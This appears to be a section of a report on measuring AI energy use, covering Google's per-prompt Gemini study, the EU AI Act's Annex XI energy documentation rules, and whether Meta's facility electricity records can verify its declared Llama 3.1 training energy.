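Google measured the energy used by the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant at 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, the energy a television uses in about nine seconds (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*).

The researchers first listed every model that helps answer Gemini users, then used internal job records to find the machines running each one. They took readings from those machines' power supplies, multiplied them by the campus's PUE, and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The 0.24 watt-hours break down as follows:

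| Component | Energy (Wh) |
|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Machines kept idle in reserve | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 |

Counting only the busy chips in the most efficient tenth of data centers would have given 0.10 watt-hours. The choice of what to count can therefore change the result by a factor of 2.4 for the same service in the same month. The study excludes users' devices and their internet connections. It also excludes training, which Elsworth and colleagues left for future work.

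The published figure can't be used to calculate total energy use either, because Google doesn't disclose the number of prompts and the figure is a median. Google chose a median because a small share of prompts can use a lot of energy, and when that happens the median understates the average. The small example run uses 2,400 MWh a day, as much as ten billion median prompts.

Google reports emissions of 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent per prompt, including a share from manufacturing the hardware. This figure uses a market-based factor of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, which accounts for Google's clean-energy purchases. With the location-based factor of 345 grams that Google also gives, which leaves those purchases out, the result would be about 0.09 grams.

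Google's method is more relevant here than its result, because if the company can trace electricity to the jobs behind one product, it could probably measure a training run the same way.

OpenAI's best-known figure comes from its chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. Elsworth and colleagues point out that he did not explain how the figure was calculated or what it included. Of the four, only Meta's model card reports training separately. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI has published the training energy of any frontier model released in 2026.

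### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI (European Union, 2024), this must include the computation used for training, the training time and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used, as readers of Meta's model card have to do.

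The annex doesn't specify whether the energy figure for "the model" should cover training, use or both. It also doesn't specify whether to include energy used by cooling or idle machines, so two providers could report very different figures for the same run.

Under the act's original timetable, the duty has applied to newly released models since August 2, 2025, while providers have until August 2, 2027 to document older ones such as Llama 3.1. Some open-source models are exempt, but not those that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the 405B model, well above that threshold.

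The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* gives providers a voluntary, standard way to comply. Signatories commit to drawing up this documentation and keeping it current. The code comes with a form, and *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that providers can use it to document energy consumption.

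Very few people will see a completed form. The law firm summary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, from Crowell & Moring, says the Annex XI material is meant for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Companies that build products on a model get a different set of information, listed in Annex XII. Under the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, providers hand over material meant for authorities only when the AI Office asks for it, and national authorities must request it through that office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose.

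The act therefore creates a record of each model's energy use but does not make it public or set a date for doing so. After a run, officials may have to wait only until the model is released and their request for the record is then answered.

The Commission may eventually introduce a simpler form of disclosure, an energy and emissions label. In April 2026 it asked AI developers to contribute to a study of energy use by May 15, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the study covers both training and use, and that it will support a common way of measuring them and the possible label. A label with a figure for training would help outsiders far more than a letter grade, but the Commission had not decided whether to introduce a label.

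### Checking a declared run against a building's records

Meta publishes both a figure for Llama 3.1 and records for its buildings, so we can test whether building records can confirm a developer's figure. The table compares the training run with Meta's electricity use in 2024. It assumes that all the training took place that year and, in the rows for single sites, at that site.

| Meta's electricity in 2024 | GWh | Share at 27.5 GWh (chips only) | Share at 50 GWh (whole facility) |
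|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | about 18,400 | 0.15% | 0.27% |
| Leased data centers | 3,100 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Prineville, Oregon | 1,728 | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| New Albany, Ohio | 521 | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| Kansas City or Mesa | under 25 each | over 100% | over 200% |

The company total does little to confirm Meta's figure for the run, because almost any figure would be consistent with it. If the run had used three times as much energy as Meta reported, it would still have accounted for less than 1% of the total.

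The site figures are slightly more informative, since Kansas City and Mesa each used too little electricity in 2024 to have hosted all the training. At other sites, the training run can't be distinguished from ordinary changes in electricity use. Simple forecasts of electricity use at Meta's sites are off by 99 GWh on average, about twice the corrected estimate for Llama 3.1. New Albany's electricity use fell by 272 GWh that year, so adding even five runs of this size would not have produced an increase.

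A building's total electricity use can show that the figure declared for a run is too high, because a run can't use more electricity than its building did. The total is much less useful for detecting a figure that is too low, which is what a company would declare if it wanted to play down a run.

Meta's own technical figures provide a better check. Dividing 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations by 30.84 million GPU-hours gives about 342 trillion calculations per second for each chip. This is roughly 35% of an H100's peak speed for this kind of work, which is normal for a large run. If Meta had reported half the GPU-hours, the rate would have been about 69%, which would have looked suspicious. But Meta supplied both the calculation count and the GPU-hours, and the check would not detect a company that understated both by the same proportion.

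A detailed power record would be much harder to evade. Meta's Llama 3 paper, in a passage quoted by Willison, describes tens of thousands of chips raising or lowering their power use together, for example when a job starts or the chips wait for one another. The data center's power draw could then change instantly by tens of megawatts. An inspector with a fast meter could try to match these changes to the run's log.

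Comparing a declared figure with a yearly total is more promising for larger runs. Suppose the small example run is at the hypothetical data center near Frankfurt, where electricity use rose from 131 to 371 GWh. If the developer declares 240 GWh for the run, the remaining 131 GWh equals the previous year's total, which would be good evidence for the figure. But if the developer used Meta's method, it would declare only about 131 GWh, leaving about 109 GWh of the increase unexplained.

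The Commission is in the best position to make this comparison, since its AI Office can request energy figures for models and the European database holds filings for data centers. But the items in Annex XI on computing and energy don't include where a run took place, so officials would have to ask. The comparison would also leave out runs in the United States, since data centers there don't file in the European database.
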